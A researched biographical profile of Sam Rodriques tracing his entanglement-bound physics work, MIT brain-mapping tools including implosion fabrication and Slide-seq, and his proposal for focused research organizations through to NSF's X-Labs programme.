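# Sam Rodriques: From Physics and Brain Mapping to Founding FutureHouse

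## Physics training and the turn to tools for mapping the brain

Samuel G. Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who co-founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems to do scientific research. FutureHouse's official biography, *Sam Rodriques*, lists his inventions in brain mapping, gene therapy and nanofabrication, and his place on TIME magazine's 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He has moved from quantum theory through laboratory biology to AI, and has also tried to change how scientists organise research.

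- 2013: bachelor's degree in physics, Haverford College, Pennsylvania
- 2014: MPhil in engineering, Churchill College, University of Cambridge
- August 2014: start in the laboratory of Edward Boyden, a developer of tools for neuroscience at MIT
- June 2019: PhD in physics, MIT, with the physicist Jeff Gore as supervisor and Boyden as co-supervisor
- 2023: launch of FutureHouse

Competitive awards paid for much of this training. Hertz Foundation's *Samuel Rodriques* lists a Churchill Scholarship, a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship and the foundation's own fellowship, followed by its thesis prize in 2019. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Mapping Cell Types, Dynamics, and Connections in Neural Circuits*, Rodriques (2019) recalled that whenever he feared a mentor would disapprove of a project, he reminded himself that the Hertz fellowship existed to give him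 freedom to innovate.

### Bounding entanglement

At Haverford, Rodriques planned to take a doctorate in theoretical physics or applied mathematics, and he worked with the physicist Peter Love on whether quantum entanglement plays a part in photosynthesis, according to Haverford College's *Samuel Rodriques '13 Receives Goldwater Scholarship*. He knew nothing about quantum information when he started working with Love, he recalled in 2013 in Haverford College's *Faculty Profile* of Love. After a year of graduate courses at Cambridge, he returned and the two began "a very ambitious project", by then more as collaborators than as teacher and student.

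Rodriques and Love's work on entanglement led to a paper with Nilanjana Datta of Cambridge. *Bounding Polynomial Entanglement Measures for Mixed States* (2018) gives a fast way to estimate how entangled a noisy quantum system is. The manuscript is dated 2018, but the Hertz Foundation says Rodriques worked on such methods at Haverford.

Two particles are entangled when separate descriptions of each do not add up to a full description of the pair. For a pure state, meaning a system whose quantum state is fully known, physicists have formulas for the amount of entanglement. Experiments usually produce mixed states, where the best available description is a list of possible pure states with a probability for each. The difficulty is that many different lists describe the same mixed state, and no measurement can tell them apart. An even mixture of two fully entangled pairs, for instance, can be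 physically identical to an even mixture of two pairs with no entanglement at all. Physicists therefore define the entanglement of a mixed state ρ as the lowest average over every list that yields it:

E(ρ) = min Σ pᵢ E(ψᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the pure state ψᵢ, and E is the chosen measure of entanglement. Finding the minimum is the hard part. A list may need as many as d² entries, where d, the rank, is the smallest number of pure states that can be mixed to produce ρ. An earlier general method repeatedly adjusts the list in the direction that lowers the average fastest, and the computation it requires grows as d⁸ log d.

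Rodriques and colleagues avoided this search by splitting ρ into parts. They proved that the pure states that could belong to a list for ρ always include at least one that scores zero on E. Their procedure finds several such states, mixes them equally into a state π₁ that also scores zero, and removes as much of π₁ from ρ as possible while leaving a valid quantum state. The remainder, ρ₁, has a lower rank than ρ. Repeating this on ρ₁ gives ρ₂, and so on. Because the rank falls every time, the process must end at a single pure state ψ, whose entanglement is easy to calculate. ρ is then a mixture of zero-scoring states and ψ, which has a known weight p, so the entanglement of ρ is at most p × E(ψ). The search for zero-scoring states is partly random, so in their main tests the team ran the procedure 200 times on each ρ and kept the lowest result.

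The computation this procedure requires grows only linearly with d. The team tried it on the three-tangle, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, the entanglement among three qubits (quantum bits) that pairs of them cannot account for. For random states of rank five, the procedure took about 4 seconds and the older method took 125. For the highest rank, the team reported about 10 seconds for the procedure and an expected 10 days for the older method. The older method gave slightly tighter answers, by 0.012 on average at rank five.

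The paper paired its upper bound with a lower bound from earlier work by Christopher Eltschka and Jens Siewert. On 30,000 random states of rank two, the bounds differed by 0.14 on average, nearly as much as the average upper bound of 0.157. The lower bound was the weaker of the two, since it was zero for more than nine in ten of these states and for almost all states of higher rank. The upper bound on its own still showed that random three-qubit states of full rank have an average three-tangle below 0.023, so they contain very little of this kind of entanglement.

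### Why physics gave way to biology

As an undergraduate, Rodriques told Haverford College that he was excited by the prospect of using physics outside the field, as theorists were doing with stock prices, traffic jams and the spread of disease. By the time he finished his doctorate, he had reason to doubt that the usual methods would work on living things. He wrote in his thesis that statistical physics works when the parts of a system are identical and interact weakly, but cells and molecules differ from one another and interact strongly. A part studied alone in a dish also seldom shows what it does in the body. The brain is even harder to study because it has more kinds of cell than other tissues, connections over long distances and much faster events. Like many researchers, he thought the way forward was to build instruments that observe far more of the parts at once.

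Rodriques's reasons for changing fields are less clear than what he worked on at MIT. YesPress' *Samuel Rodriques*, an unsigned profile, says he decided that quantum information had too few unsolved problems left, and quotes him on biology's "rich supply of great mysteries". It gives no source for the decision or the quote, so the story deserves little weight, though it fits his own later description of his interests. In Foresight Institute's *Sam Rodriques*, a first-person biography, nearly every problem he names is biological: regenerating limbs, putting humans into hibernation, interfacing with the brain, and measuring which things are conscious.

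Genomics gave him a model of complete observation. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them, a pattern known as gene expression. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, so RNA sequencing can show which genes are active. By 2019 biologists could measure the expression of every gene in individual cells.

Neuroscience had nothing comparable to this, by the estimates Rodriques gave in the thesis. Methods for recording neural activity fell short of covering a whole mouse brain by a factor of 100,000 to a million, and methods for measuring connections between neurons fell short by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Techniques that show where in a tissue each gene is active covered about 1% of the genome. The most complete record of connections would be a connectome, a map of every synapse (the junction between two neurons) in a brain. Biologists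 had long had a connectome for the worm *C. elegans* and constantly used it as a source of hypotheses, but they had none for any mammal.

In 2019, Rodriques thus thought the problem was a shortage of data. Winn reports in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* that he later described another worry from those years, that nobody would have time to read all the necessary information about the brain even if it were available.

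The thesis covers six tools. Rodriques and his colleagues got three of them working in the laboratory: implosion fabrication, an RNA recorder, and Slide-seq, a method for mapping gene expression across a slice of tissue. The other three, an optical probe, a protein sequencer and a scheme for mapping connections, remained designs. He credited Adam Marblestone, a colleague whose own thesis was on scalable interfaces to biology, with helping to originate five of the six ideas.

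### Implosion fabrication

In November 2014, Fei Chen and Paul Tillberg presented expansion microscopy to their colleagues in Boyden's laboratory. The technique embeds a biological sample in a gel and swells the gel with water, which moves the details far enough apart for an ordinary microscope to resolve them. Rodriques asked whether the process could run in reverse, so that one might build an object at a size that is easy to work with and then shrink it to the nanoscale.

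Most nanofabrication methods build up flat layers. Laser methods could already write three-dimensional shapes, but only in polymer and only if the shapes supported themselves. Implosion fabrication removes both limits in four steps, which Rodriques described as follows.

1. The researcher swells a hydrogel, a mesh of absorbent polymer, in water. Its pores are wide enough to let chemicals in.
2. A solution of fluorescein, a fluorescent dye, soaks into the gel, and a laser traces the desired shape. Dye molecules bind to the mesh only at the laser's focus, where the light is intense enough for them to absorb two photons at once. Each carries a reactive chemical group that serves as an anchor.
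3. After washing out the loose dye, the researcher adds the building material, which attaches to the anchors. It can be metal particles, semiconductor particles, protein or DNA. Because this material is absent while the laser is on, its own response to light does not matter.
4. Hydrochloric acid or a magnesium salt makes the gel collapse over several hours, and drying shrinks it further. The gel stays in place as a scaffold, so pieces that do not touch each other keep their positions.

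The standard gel shrank by a factor of 10.6 in width and 34.8 in depth, reducing its volume nearly 4,000-fold. The extra shrinkage in depth was consistent enough that the team could compensate for it, drawing a tall block that dried into a cube. A second recipe with less cross-linking shrank about 20-fold in width, but the gel was so delicate that they did little else with it. To find the smallest feature they could make, they drew lines one laser spot wide, attached gold particles and measured the shrunken lines with an electron microscope. The lines were 59.6 nanometres across on average, roughly a tenth of the wavelength of visible light.

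The gold particles were too far apart to conduct, so to make wires the team grew silver on them in the swollen gel, shrank the gel, and then fused the silver grains with the same laser that had drawn the pattern. Ten wires made this way had an average resistance of 2.85 ohms, compared with 0.38 ohms for solid silver of the same shape, which means they conducted about 13% as well as the bulk metal.

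The foreword to this chapter describes in unusual detail who did what. Marblestone first saw a use for the idea, in positioning folded DNA structures, and Mark Skylar-Scott helped set up the dye chemistry. Daniel Oran, who had a degree in photography, got the patterning to work. In 2016 he also proposed the silver step, which he adapted from an old photographic process. Rodriques worked out the shrinking in acid and the laser fusing, and wrote most of the manuscript. Ruixuan Gao joined Oran and Rodriques to test the resolution. Oran then did most of the experimental work for more than a year, while Rodriques had moved largely to planning and analysis. Oran also insisted on sending the paper to *Science*.

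Rodriques acknowledged that they had built a method before they had a problem for it, and that its application was still unclear at the time of the first paper. He later came to think that its most valuable feature was the ability to vary a material's density smoothly through the gel, which would allow flat optical components. Research has gone in that direction. *Technologies for creating and repairing complex systems*, a page from Boyden's laboratory, the Synthetic Neurobiology Group, lists 2026 papers on three-dimensional optical structures, two of them co-written by Oran.

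### Recorders, sequencers and barcodes

Rodriques's first project at MIT was an optical probe for recording neural activity. Electrodes that record from hundreds of places at once are about 100 microns thick and damage the brain when inserted. Lowell Wood had suggested to Marblestone that an optical fibre might travel through the blood vessels instead. Pulses of light sent down the fibre would reflect from points along it, and changes in the reflections would show where neurons were firing. A neuron's voltage is about 100 millionths of a volt outside the cell, and Marblestone could not find a sensitive enough way to turn it into an optical change. In his first week, Rodriques proposed using an effect that depends on the amount of electric charge in a semiconductor and can be amplified by a high-capacitance layer. The design fit 1,000 recording sites into a fibre less than 10 microns thick,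 narrow enough in principle to pass through fine blood vessels. The calculation assumed films of material that nobody had yet tested in this setting, and the probe might also have heated the brain. The two published the design but never tried to build it because, Rodriques wrote, they lacked experience with the fabrication methods and the materials.

**The RNA recorder** had the same purpose and needed no implant. Rodriques called it RNA Tickertape in his thesis and published it in 2021 as RNA timestamps. An enzyme gradually makes small edits to a specially tagged RNA, so the number of edits indicates how long ago the cell made it. Because firing switches on certain genes in a neuron, sequencing the RNA could in principle show when the neuron had been active. Rodriques estimated that the method could record from tens of millions of neurons or more for around $10,000, when the best methods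 reached at most 0.1% of the neurons in a mouse brain. The demonstrations were much smaller, in single mammalian cells and in cultured neurons. He credited Ellen Zhong, then a student on a short placement in the laboratory, with outstanding contributions.

Protein sequencing addressed a weakness of RNA methods. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, but the amount of RNA for a protein is an unreliable guide to the amount of the protein. Between January and March 2015, Rodriques worked out how to read single protein fragments using 17 binding molecules that Jim Havranek and Ben Borgo had identified. These molecules attach to the amino acid at the end of a chain, and most of them bind to several kinds of amino acid. But each amino acid has its own pattern of strong and weak binding across the set, which researchers can measure under a microscope by tracking fluorescent binders as they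 attach and detach. A chemical reaction then cuts off the end amino acid and exposes the next one. In simulations, the method identified 97.5% of amino acids correctly with 35 minutes of observation.

The experiments failed. Rodriques blamed inexperience, since he was in his first year and his partners Andrew Payne and Oran were not yet graduate students. They then held back the theory for fear that others would beat them to a working version. It came out only in March 2019, after Marblestone retrieved the manuscript and proposed submitting it. Rodriques noted that the field had still made practically no progress on the problem by then.

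Connectome barcoding was the most ambitious of the designs. Neuroscientists map connections with electron microscopes, which show the shapes of cells but not the molecules in them. Software must follow each fibre from image to image, and correcting its errors in a single cubic millimetre would take people hundreds of millions of hours, by the thesis's figures. Rodriques proposed giving every neuron its own molecular barcode, which an optical microscope could read anywhere along the cell. Researchers could then match distant pieces of the same neuron without tracing the path between them, and could also see the proteins at each synapse. He estimated that mapping a complete mouse brain would cost $60 million and take three years. No university laboratory was set up for a project of that kind, and he devoted the last chapter of the thesis to who could do it.

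## Slide-seq: how the method works and what Rodriques contributed

Slide-seq addressed one of the gaps Rodriques described in his thesis, the lack of a way to see where in a tissue each gene is active. It belongs to spatial transcriptomics, a family of techniques that measure gene expression and record where each RNA molecule came from. Ordinary single-cell sequencing loses those locations because researchers must first break the tissue into loose cells.

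In 2017, when Rodriques joined the project, biologists had two main ways to record where RNA was in tissue. Imaging methods used fluorescent probes that stick to particular RNA molecules. They could locate a molecule within a single cell, but researchers had to choose the genes in advance and needed specialised equipment. The other method was to lay the tissue on a slide covered in spots of DNA that catch RNA from any gene. The first such slide had 1,007 spots, each 100 microns across, according to the review *Multimodal spatial omics*. Many mammalian cells are about 10 microns across, so each spot mixed RNA from many cells. In *Slide-seq*, Rodriques, Stickels and colleagues (2019) put the resolution of these slides at hundreds of microns, too coarse to show important features of tissue.

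### From a slice of tissue to a map

Slide-seq replaces the spots with beads 10 microns wide, which a supplier coats with strands of DNA. Every strand on a bead carries the same barcode, a sequence of bases that identifies the bead. To make the barcodes, the supplier splits the beads into batches, adds a different base to the strands in each batch, mixes the beads and repeats. The team read 14 bases of each barcode, enough for about 268 million codes. A short random sequence follows the barcode and differs from strand to strand, so that software can count each RNA molecule only once. Each strand ends in 30 thymines, which bind to the run of adenines at the end of most messenger RNA, the kind that carries instructions for making proteins.

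The researcher makes a single layer of beads, called a puck, by spraying liquid tape onto a glass coverslip, spinning the beads down onto it, and rinsing away those that do not touch the tape. About 70,000 beads remain in a disc 3 millimetres across. They land at random, so the researcher sequences the barcodes in place to find out where each one is. In each round, short fluorescent pieces of DNA attach to the strands in colours that depend on the bases there, and a microscope then photographs the puck. Software turns the photographs into a list of barcodes and their positions.

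Next, the researcher cuts a 10-micron slice of frozen tissue, lays it on the puck and melts it on by holding a finger under the glass. Over 15 minutes in a salt solution, RNA from the tissue binds to the beads beneath it. An enzyme then copies each RNA molecule into DNA by extending the strand that the RNA is bound to, so the copy carries the bead's barcode. The researcher digests the tissue, washes the beads off the glass, and amplifies and sequences the copies. Software matches each barcode to the list from the microscope, allowing for up to two errors, to find where in the tissue the molecule came from.

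The map would blur if RNA drifted sideways before it bound. To check for this, the team measured the width of a thin layer of neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They found no detectable difference between the width measured with Slide-seq and the width measured with an imaging method on neighbouring slices.

### Assigning cell types to mixed beads

A bead is about as wide as a cell, but the beads do not line up with the cells, so one bead often catches RNA from two or more cells. The team wrote a program called NMFreg (non-negative matrix factorization regression) to work out which cell types contributed RNA to each bead. It relies on a single-cell RNA sequencing atlas in which biologists had already labelled each cell by type.

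The program first reduces the atlas to a small number of factors, 25 for the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. A factor is a pattern of gene expression, and a weighted sum of factors approximates the expression of any cell in the atlas. The program assigns each factor to the cell type in which it is most often the strongest. It then looks for the mix of factors that best reproduces the RNA on each bead:

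bead ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₅f₂₅

Here f₁ to f₂₅ are the factors. The weights w₁ to w₂₅ cannot be negative, because a cell cannot contribute a negative amount of RNA. The program adjusts the weights to a common scale, then takes the factor with the largest weight as the bead's main cell type.

To count mixed beads, the team treated a cell type as present if the combined weight of its factors was at least half the combined weight of all factors. The team combined weights by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so more than one type can pass. For example, two types that contribute equally each score about 71% of the total. On seven pucks from the cerebellum, 65.8% of beads matched one cell type and 32.6% matched two, though these shares depend on the cutoff.

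The beads had to be small. When the team merged neighbouring beads by computer into 100-micron squares, NMFreg could confidently identify only granule cells (small, densely packed neurons), white matter and the choroid plexus, which produces cerebrospinal fluid.

### Looking for patterns gene by gene

The 2019 version of Slide-seq missed most of the RNA in the tissue. The team estimated that a bead in one part of the hippocampus captured 2.7% as much RNA as Drop-seq, an established single-cell method, captured from a cell of the same kind. *SPARK-X*, a later paper on statistical methods, used cerebellar data from the project in which 99.46% of the entries in the table of genes and beads were zero.

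Rodriques wrote that most beads of a given cell type therefore fail to show most of that type's key marker genes. This made Slide-seq a poor way to discover new cell types or to compare cells of one type in two places. When researchers compare astrocytes, a kind of support cell, in two parts of the brain, the differences they find typically come from contamination by neighbouring cells. He instead analysed each gene separately, testing whether its RNA was scattered at random, regardless of the cell types on the beads. He wrote that even four copies of an RNA are very strong evidence of a pattern if they all lie next to each other.

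A simplified illustration shows why. Suppose a puck has 22,700 usable beads, the average in the team's largest experiment, and four of them have each caught one copy of a rare RNA. If the copies fall at random, the chance that a second copy lands among the 20 beads nearest to the first is 20/22,700, or about 1 in 1,100. The chance that all three of the other copies do so is

(20/22,700)³ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

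or 7 in 10 billion. Even in a search through 20,000 genes, the chance of finding one such cluster by accident would be only about 1 in 70,000.

This illustration assumes that every bead is equally likely to catch the RNA. But some beads catch more than others, and copies of any gene will tend to cluster where those beads are. Rodriques devised a test that allows for this. It measures the distances between all pairs of beads that hold a gene's RNA, then picks the same number of beads at random 1,000 times, favouring those that caught more RNA overall. A gene passes if its distances differ from the random average by more than those of almost all the random sets. The team tested only genes that appeared on at least 15 beads, so they would have left out a gene with four copies.

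Rodriques also devised a test for pairs of genes whose RNA appears in the same places. It draws a square about 64 microns wide around each bead that holds a gene's RNA, then compares the overlap between two genes' squares with the overlap after random rearrangements.

### Results in the mouse brain

The largest experiment covered 66 slices of one mouse hippocampus. The team collected data from 1.5 million beads and stacked the slices into a three-dimensional map. NMFreg matched each of 770,000 beads to a single cell type. The laboratory work, apart from making the pucks, took about 40 person-hours with standard equipment. Sequencing cost about $200 to $500 per puck, which would come to about $13,000 to $33,000 for all 66.

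In the cerebellum, the team studied the layer that contains Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry signals out of the cerebellar cortex. Biologists knew some genes are active in stripes across this layer, but not how many. Rodriques's test identified 669 genes with a non-random distribution there. He wrote in the thesis that the list presumably included many false positives. The threshold would let through about 1 in 200 genes by chance, and a gene needed to pass on only one of 14 pucks. The team therefore looked for genes that tracked one of two known stripe markers more closely than the other, which left 126. Some of these may explain why Purkinje cells in different stripes have different electrical properties. The team also found that the stripes extended to granule cells and Bergmann glia, a kind of support cell, which earlier single-cell studies had not shown.

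The team also used Slide-seq to follow the brain's response to injury. They pushed a needle into the cortex of mice and examined the tissue at three later times:

- **2 hours:** RNA for haemoglobin, from blood, marked the wound. Only ribosomal RNA and RNA from *Fos*, a gene that responds to neural activity, followed the same pattern.
- **3 days:** Immune cells had gathered in the wound. A layer of dividing cells about 92 microns thick bordered them, followed by a layer of astrocytes.
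- **2 weeks:** Immune cells filled the wound, and a scar of astrocytes about 37 microns thick surrounded it. Some of the brain's own immune cells, the microglia, had passed through the scar into areas rich in neurons.

At both 3 days and 2 weeks, several genes that respond to neural activity were more active in a region about 0.7 millimetres wide around the injury. This suggests that the damage had lasting effects well beyond the scar. But at each of these times, all the pucks came from a single mouse, so the results cannot show how much the response varies between animals.

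### Who did what

Rodriques listed Slide-seq among his primary contributions in his thesis abstract, but he made clear in the foreword to the Slide-seq chapter that the idea was not his. As he understood it, Evan Macosko proposed it to Fei Chen, who had earlier presented expansion microscopy to Boyden's laboratory. Robert Stickels also claimed to have thought of it before meeting Macosko. Chen brought the idea to Rodriques in spring 2017. Rodriques hoped to combine it with barcoded RNA to trace where large numbers of neurons send their fibres, which was close to the aim of his connectome design.

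In the early work, Rodriques figured out how to make the pucks and read their barcodes, and he called the sequencing and image reconstruction relatively straightforward. Stickels had the harder job of capturing enough RNA. In November 2017, he found that holding the beads with liquid tape instead of acrylamide raised the RNA yield five- to tenfold. Letting the RNA bind in a salt solution instead of dry raised it about another fivefold.

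As the project went on, Rodriques concentrated on data analysis. Joshua Welch suggested using the existing program Liger to assign cell types. Rodriques noticed that Liger defined the types slightly differently for each puck, and proposed using the single-cell atlas's definitions for every puck. Aleksandrina Goeva developed this idea into NMFreg. Rodriques credited himself with the two tests for spatial patterns that were the basis for the Purkinje and injury results.

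The order of authors on the published paper is consistent with this account. Rodriques and Stickels are first and second, Goeva is third, and Chen and Macosko are last, where heads of laboratories usually appear. A patent application lists Rodriques, Stickels, Carly Martin, Chen and Macosko as inventors. Neither list shows who did what, so the finer details depend on Rodriques's own account.

### Later versions and commercial use

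Macosko and Chen continued to develop Slide-seq at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Broad Institute's *Implementation of Slide-seq for high-resolution, whole-transcriptome human tissue maps* (2019) outlines a project led by Macosko to apply the method to human tissue.

In *Highly sensitive spatial transcriptomics at near-cellular resolution with Slide-seqV2*, Stickels, Murray and colleagues (2021) reported a new version that caught about ten times as much RNA as the original, or about half as much as single-cell sequencing. Ten times the original 2.7% would be only 27%, so the two comparisons cannot have used the same baseline. Rodriques was not an author. According to the Broad Institute, the team used the new version to find RNAs in the branches of hippocampal neurons and to follow the development of the mouse neocortex. Mixed beads remained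 a problem, and the review *Spatial Transcriptomics* estimates that 30% of beads may hold RNA from several cells.

Macosko and Chen's groups later found a way to avoid mixed beads. In *Slide-tags enables single-nucleus barcoding*, Russell, Weir and colleagues (2024) added barcodes to cell nuclei that were still in the tissue. Researchers can then sequence each nucleus separately and use its barcodes to work out where it came from.

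Macosko, Chen and Rodriques were also the academic co-founders of Curio Bioscience, a company in Palo Alto, California. In February 2023, when Rodriques was a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute, Curio launched a Slide-seq kit called Seeker. It later added a kit called Trekker, which uses Slide-tags. 10x Genomics, which makes a rival platform called Visium, took Curio to court in Europe over a patent. By Curio's account, the court found that Seeker did not infringe the patent's main claim, but ordered Curio not to offer, in countries including France and Germany, any product that would infringe another claim.

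The Japanese company Takara Bio bought Curio on January 15, 2025, according to its adviser on the purchase, Houlihan Lokey. In October 2025, Takara Bio announced that it had moved production of both kits to its own facilities. It announced new features only for Trekker, including support for tissue preserved in formalin and paraffin, which is how tissue is often archived. Seeker is designed for fresh frozen tissue, according to the University of Minnesota's *Curio Seeker*.

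Slide-seq is still a recognised method, but it no longer has the finest resolution. Tsuyuzaki (2026) lists it with Visium and other sequencing-based platforms in *Ten quick tips for spatial transcriptomics analysis*. Visium, with spots 55 microns across, is the most widely used commercial platform of this type, according to the review *Spatial transcriptomics in Alzheimer's disease*. In 2024, 10x Genomics released Visium HD, which has squares 2 microns wide.

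The review *Spatial Multi-Omics Integration with Mass Spectrometry Imaging* uses Slide-seq to illustrate barcoded capture, but its examples of current high-resolution platforms are Visium HD, Stereo-seq, Xenium and CosMx. The first two use sequencing, and Stereo-seq's capture points are 0.5 microns apart. Xenium and CosMx use imaging and still detect only genes chosen in advance, now about 5,000 for Xenium and 6,000 for CosMx.

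## Focused research organizations and the Francis Crick Institute

In the last chapter of his thesis, Rodriques discussed who could take on projects like the mouse connectome. His ideas came largely from conversations in early 2019 with Boyden, Oran, then MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito, and several others. Marblestone reviewed the final draft. Rodriques proposed a new kind of institution, the focused research organization (FRO). It would be a nonprofit team, run like a start-up, with a limited time to reach one scientific or technical goal.

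### Projects without a home

Academic scientists win grants and publish papers by being original. Rodriques thought this worked well for producing ideas but badly for developing them. Once a laboratory has published a proof of concept, it gains little by making the method reliable enough for others to use. Because recognition goes to whoever publishes first, laboratories keep their progress secret, duplicate one another's work and never learn from one another's failures. A paper with many authors also gives each of them less credit, which is a problem for young scientists. Rodriques was concerned that academic laboratories cannot hold a large group to a single goal for years, which he distinguished from the familiar complaint that funders avoid risk.

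Companies can do that, but they have to make money for their investors. A ten-year project ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere, so it must pay off far better than a quick project with the same cost. US patents also last only 20 years. Rodriques wrote that even if the human genome had been patentable, the patents would have been close to expiring by 2019, just as genetic medicine was maturing.

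The connectome suited neither setting. The microscopes alone would cost $5 million to $50 million, and the map might have no commercial use until it was complete. Rodriques imagined three laboratories agreeing to work on it together. The tissue laboratory realises it can publish its barcoding method alone, and spends a year studying schizophrenia to give the paper a scientific result. The microscopy laboratory invents a new microscope, although improving an existing one would serve the project better. In the computing laboratory, the graduate student writing the image-processing software doubts she will be first author, so she moves to another project and quickly gets two or three papers. After two years, all three laboratories have done very well but are no closer to completing the connectome.

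This example is invented, but Rodriques also gave a real one. In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, divided $100 million among three teams for a five-year project called MICrONS, which aimed to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit that runs large team projects, received $18.7 million, and by 2019 it appeared to have scaled up its imaging enough to reach the goal. A grant of similar size went to a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon, Cold Spring Harbor, Harvard and MIT. That grant had led to several papers, including a forthcoming one from Boyden's laboratory, but most were largely unrelated and had authors from only one of the institutions. Rodriques could not tell how far the third team, at Harvard, had got with its $28 million.

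He concluded that large grants probably succeed only where a non-academic research structure already exists. One success and one disappointment are weak evidence for that, since the teams may have differed in many ways besides structure.

### The rules and the budget

Rodriques set out how an FRO should work:

- The founders choose numerical targets in their original proposal, and a board of directors uses them to monitor progress.
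- Staff earn salaries comparable to those in companies. Since a nonprofit has no shares to offer, they receive shares in any companies that spin out of it.
- Leaders hold no active academic posts, which keeps them from dividing their attention or diverting money to their own laboratories. University faculty may advise.
- The organisation closes after three or four years, so that any further work has to start with a fresh look at its approach and goals.
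- For-profit companies take over the technology, and some of their revenue or shares helps to pay for new FROs.

He preferred targets for speed to targets for total output. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. A team that took five years to map one cubic millimetre would need 2,500 years to map the whole brain at that rate. Another team might spend the five years improving its methods and then map a tenth of a cubic millimetre in a day. It would have mapped less, but could finish the brain in 5,000 days, or under 14 years. Targets like these would also remove the reason for secrecy, because an FRO would benefit from anyone's progress towards them.

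For a biotechnology FRO, Rodriques suggested $15 million in direct costs over three years, with 10 to 15 people at an average salary of $150,000. The salaries come to

10 × $150,000 × 3 = $4.5 million

15 × $150,000 × 3 = $6.75 million

which leaves $10.5 million with the smaller team and $8.25 million with the larger one. Equipment and reagents have to come out of this, as do payroll taxes and benefits if the salary figure excludes them. The whole budget is a quarter of the $60 million that he estimated for a complete mouse connectome. An FRO of this size could therefore make the mapping method cheaper and faster, but could not pay for the map.

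Rodriques favoured a nonprofit structure for FROs because a nonprofit can work freely with universities and share its findings. A company that set out to map the brain might build the necessary microscopes and then end up selling them instead. The biotechnology company Celera had raised $300 million to sequence the human genome and patent it, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that natural gene sequences are not patentable. Rodriques also considered the "capped-profit" structure that OpenAI had adopted in 2019, which let investors earn up to 100 times their money. He thought it a poor fit for FROs because it relied on a clear business model.

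Setting up and dismantling a laboratory every few years is expensive, so he wanted an umbrella organisation to provide space and administrative support. It would also hold the stakes in spin-off companies. Those stakes would probably pay out long after an FRO had closed, so the first money had to come from philanthropists or corporate donors. He hoped the US government would eventually start 100 projects a year at $5 million a year each for three years, at an annual cost of $1.5 billion.

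### From memo to working organisations

Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) proposed a more modest version to the US government in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, a memo that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published that September. They urged the next administration to create 16 FROs over four years for about $1 billion in total. Each FRO would be much larger than the one in the thesis, with $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years. Rodriques and Marblestone put less emphasis on earning money from spin-offs, and wanted FROs to license their inventions or release them publicly. They also suggested that a programme manager, rather than a committee of peer reviewers, should lead the choice of projects.

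Federal agencies were not ready to try FROs until philanthropists had gone first and answered some basic questions about them, according to *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026). Daniel Correa, the head of FAS, had championed the original proposal.

In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that closely resembles Rodriques's umbrella organisation. It looks for suitable projects, helps raise money for them and sits on their boards. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, describes looking for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could complete in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. By December 2025 Convergent had launched ten FROs.

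One of them, E11 Bio, works on the problem that Rodriques used as his example. It combines expansion microscopy with protein barcodes, as his own connectome design did, and aims to make mapping the brain's wiring 100 times cheaper. Other FROs have produced tools and data that outsiders can use:

- EvE Bio released the largest public dataset of interactions between approved small-molecule drugs and human receptor proteins.
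- Lean FRO develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Google DeepMind used it in the AI system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Forest Neurotech made the first functional images of human brain activity with an ultrasound chip.
- Parallel Squared Technology Institute found ways to analyse the proteins in over 27 times as many samples at once.

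Supporters have sometimes overstated these results. Correa describes the last one as a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, but Marblestone and colleagues describe it as an increase in the number of samples that can run in parallel. The two are equivalent only if every other cost stays fixed. Most of the evidence also comes from people who run or promote FROs, and a list of achievements cannot show what universities would have done with the same money. Some projects are still at an early stage. The Dragonfly telescope, for example, had only collected first light with a prototype.

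Convergent's experience has changed some of the original rules. Its founders had worried that good scientists would not give up academic freedom or potentially valuable shares, but recruitment proved manageable, except for some jobs where technology companies pay far more. Setting targets years in advance was harder than they expected, so they now give each FRO a fixed overall aim and revise its short-term goals several times a year. Many scientists also had no training in running a fast-growing team, so Convergent recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry.

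Rodriques has also relaxed his views on FROs. In FAS's December 2025 interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, he called the model "still an experiment". He said the five-year term was only a guideline and a mission might need three years or seven, or several separate projects. He strongly disagreed with founders who thought secure funding let them ignore publishing and fundraising, because both bring feedback. He also said FutureHouse was "a bit different from a canonical FRO".

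### Federal money and its critics

The interview coincided with the first large federal programme of this kind. The US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund independent research teams outside the usual academic structures (NSF, 2025). The plan came five years after the memo and also drew on other proposals. In August 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had called for 25 federally funded "X-Labs". IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* includes a category for focused nonprofits that build research tools, much like FROs.

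In May 2026 NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and committed up to $1.5 billion over ten years. Rodriques had hoped in 2019 that the government would spend that much every year. The first topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems, and in September NSF added AI for physical systems, biological sequence and function, and the physical limits of computing.

A chosen team first receives up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. If NSF approves the plan, the team receives $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years and can win a second period on the same terms. A team that passes every stage could therefore receive around $300 million, 20 times the sample budget in the thesis. Researchers must work on the project full-time after the planning stage but need not leave their universities. Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*,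 reported that NSF could instead reimburse a university for a researcher's salary.

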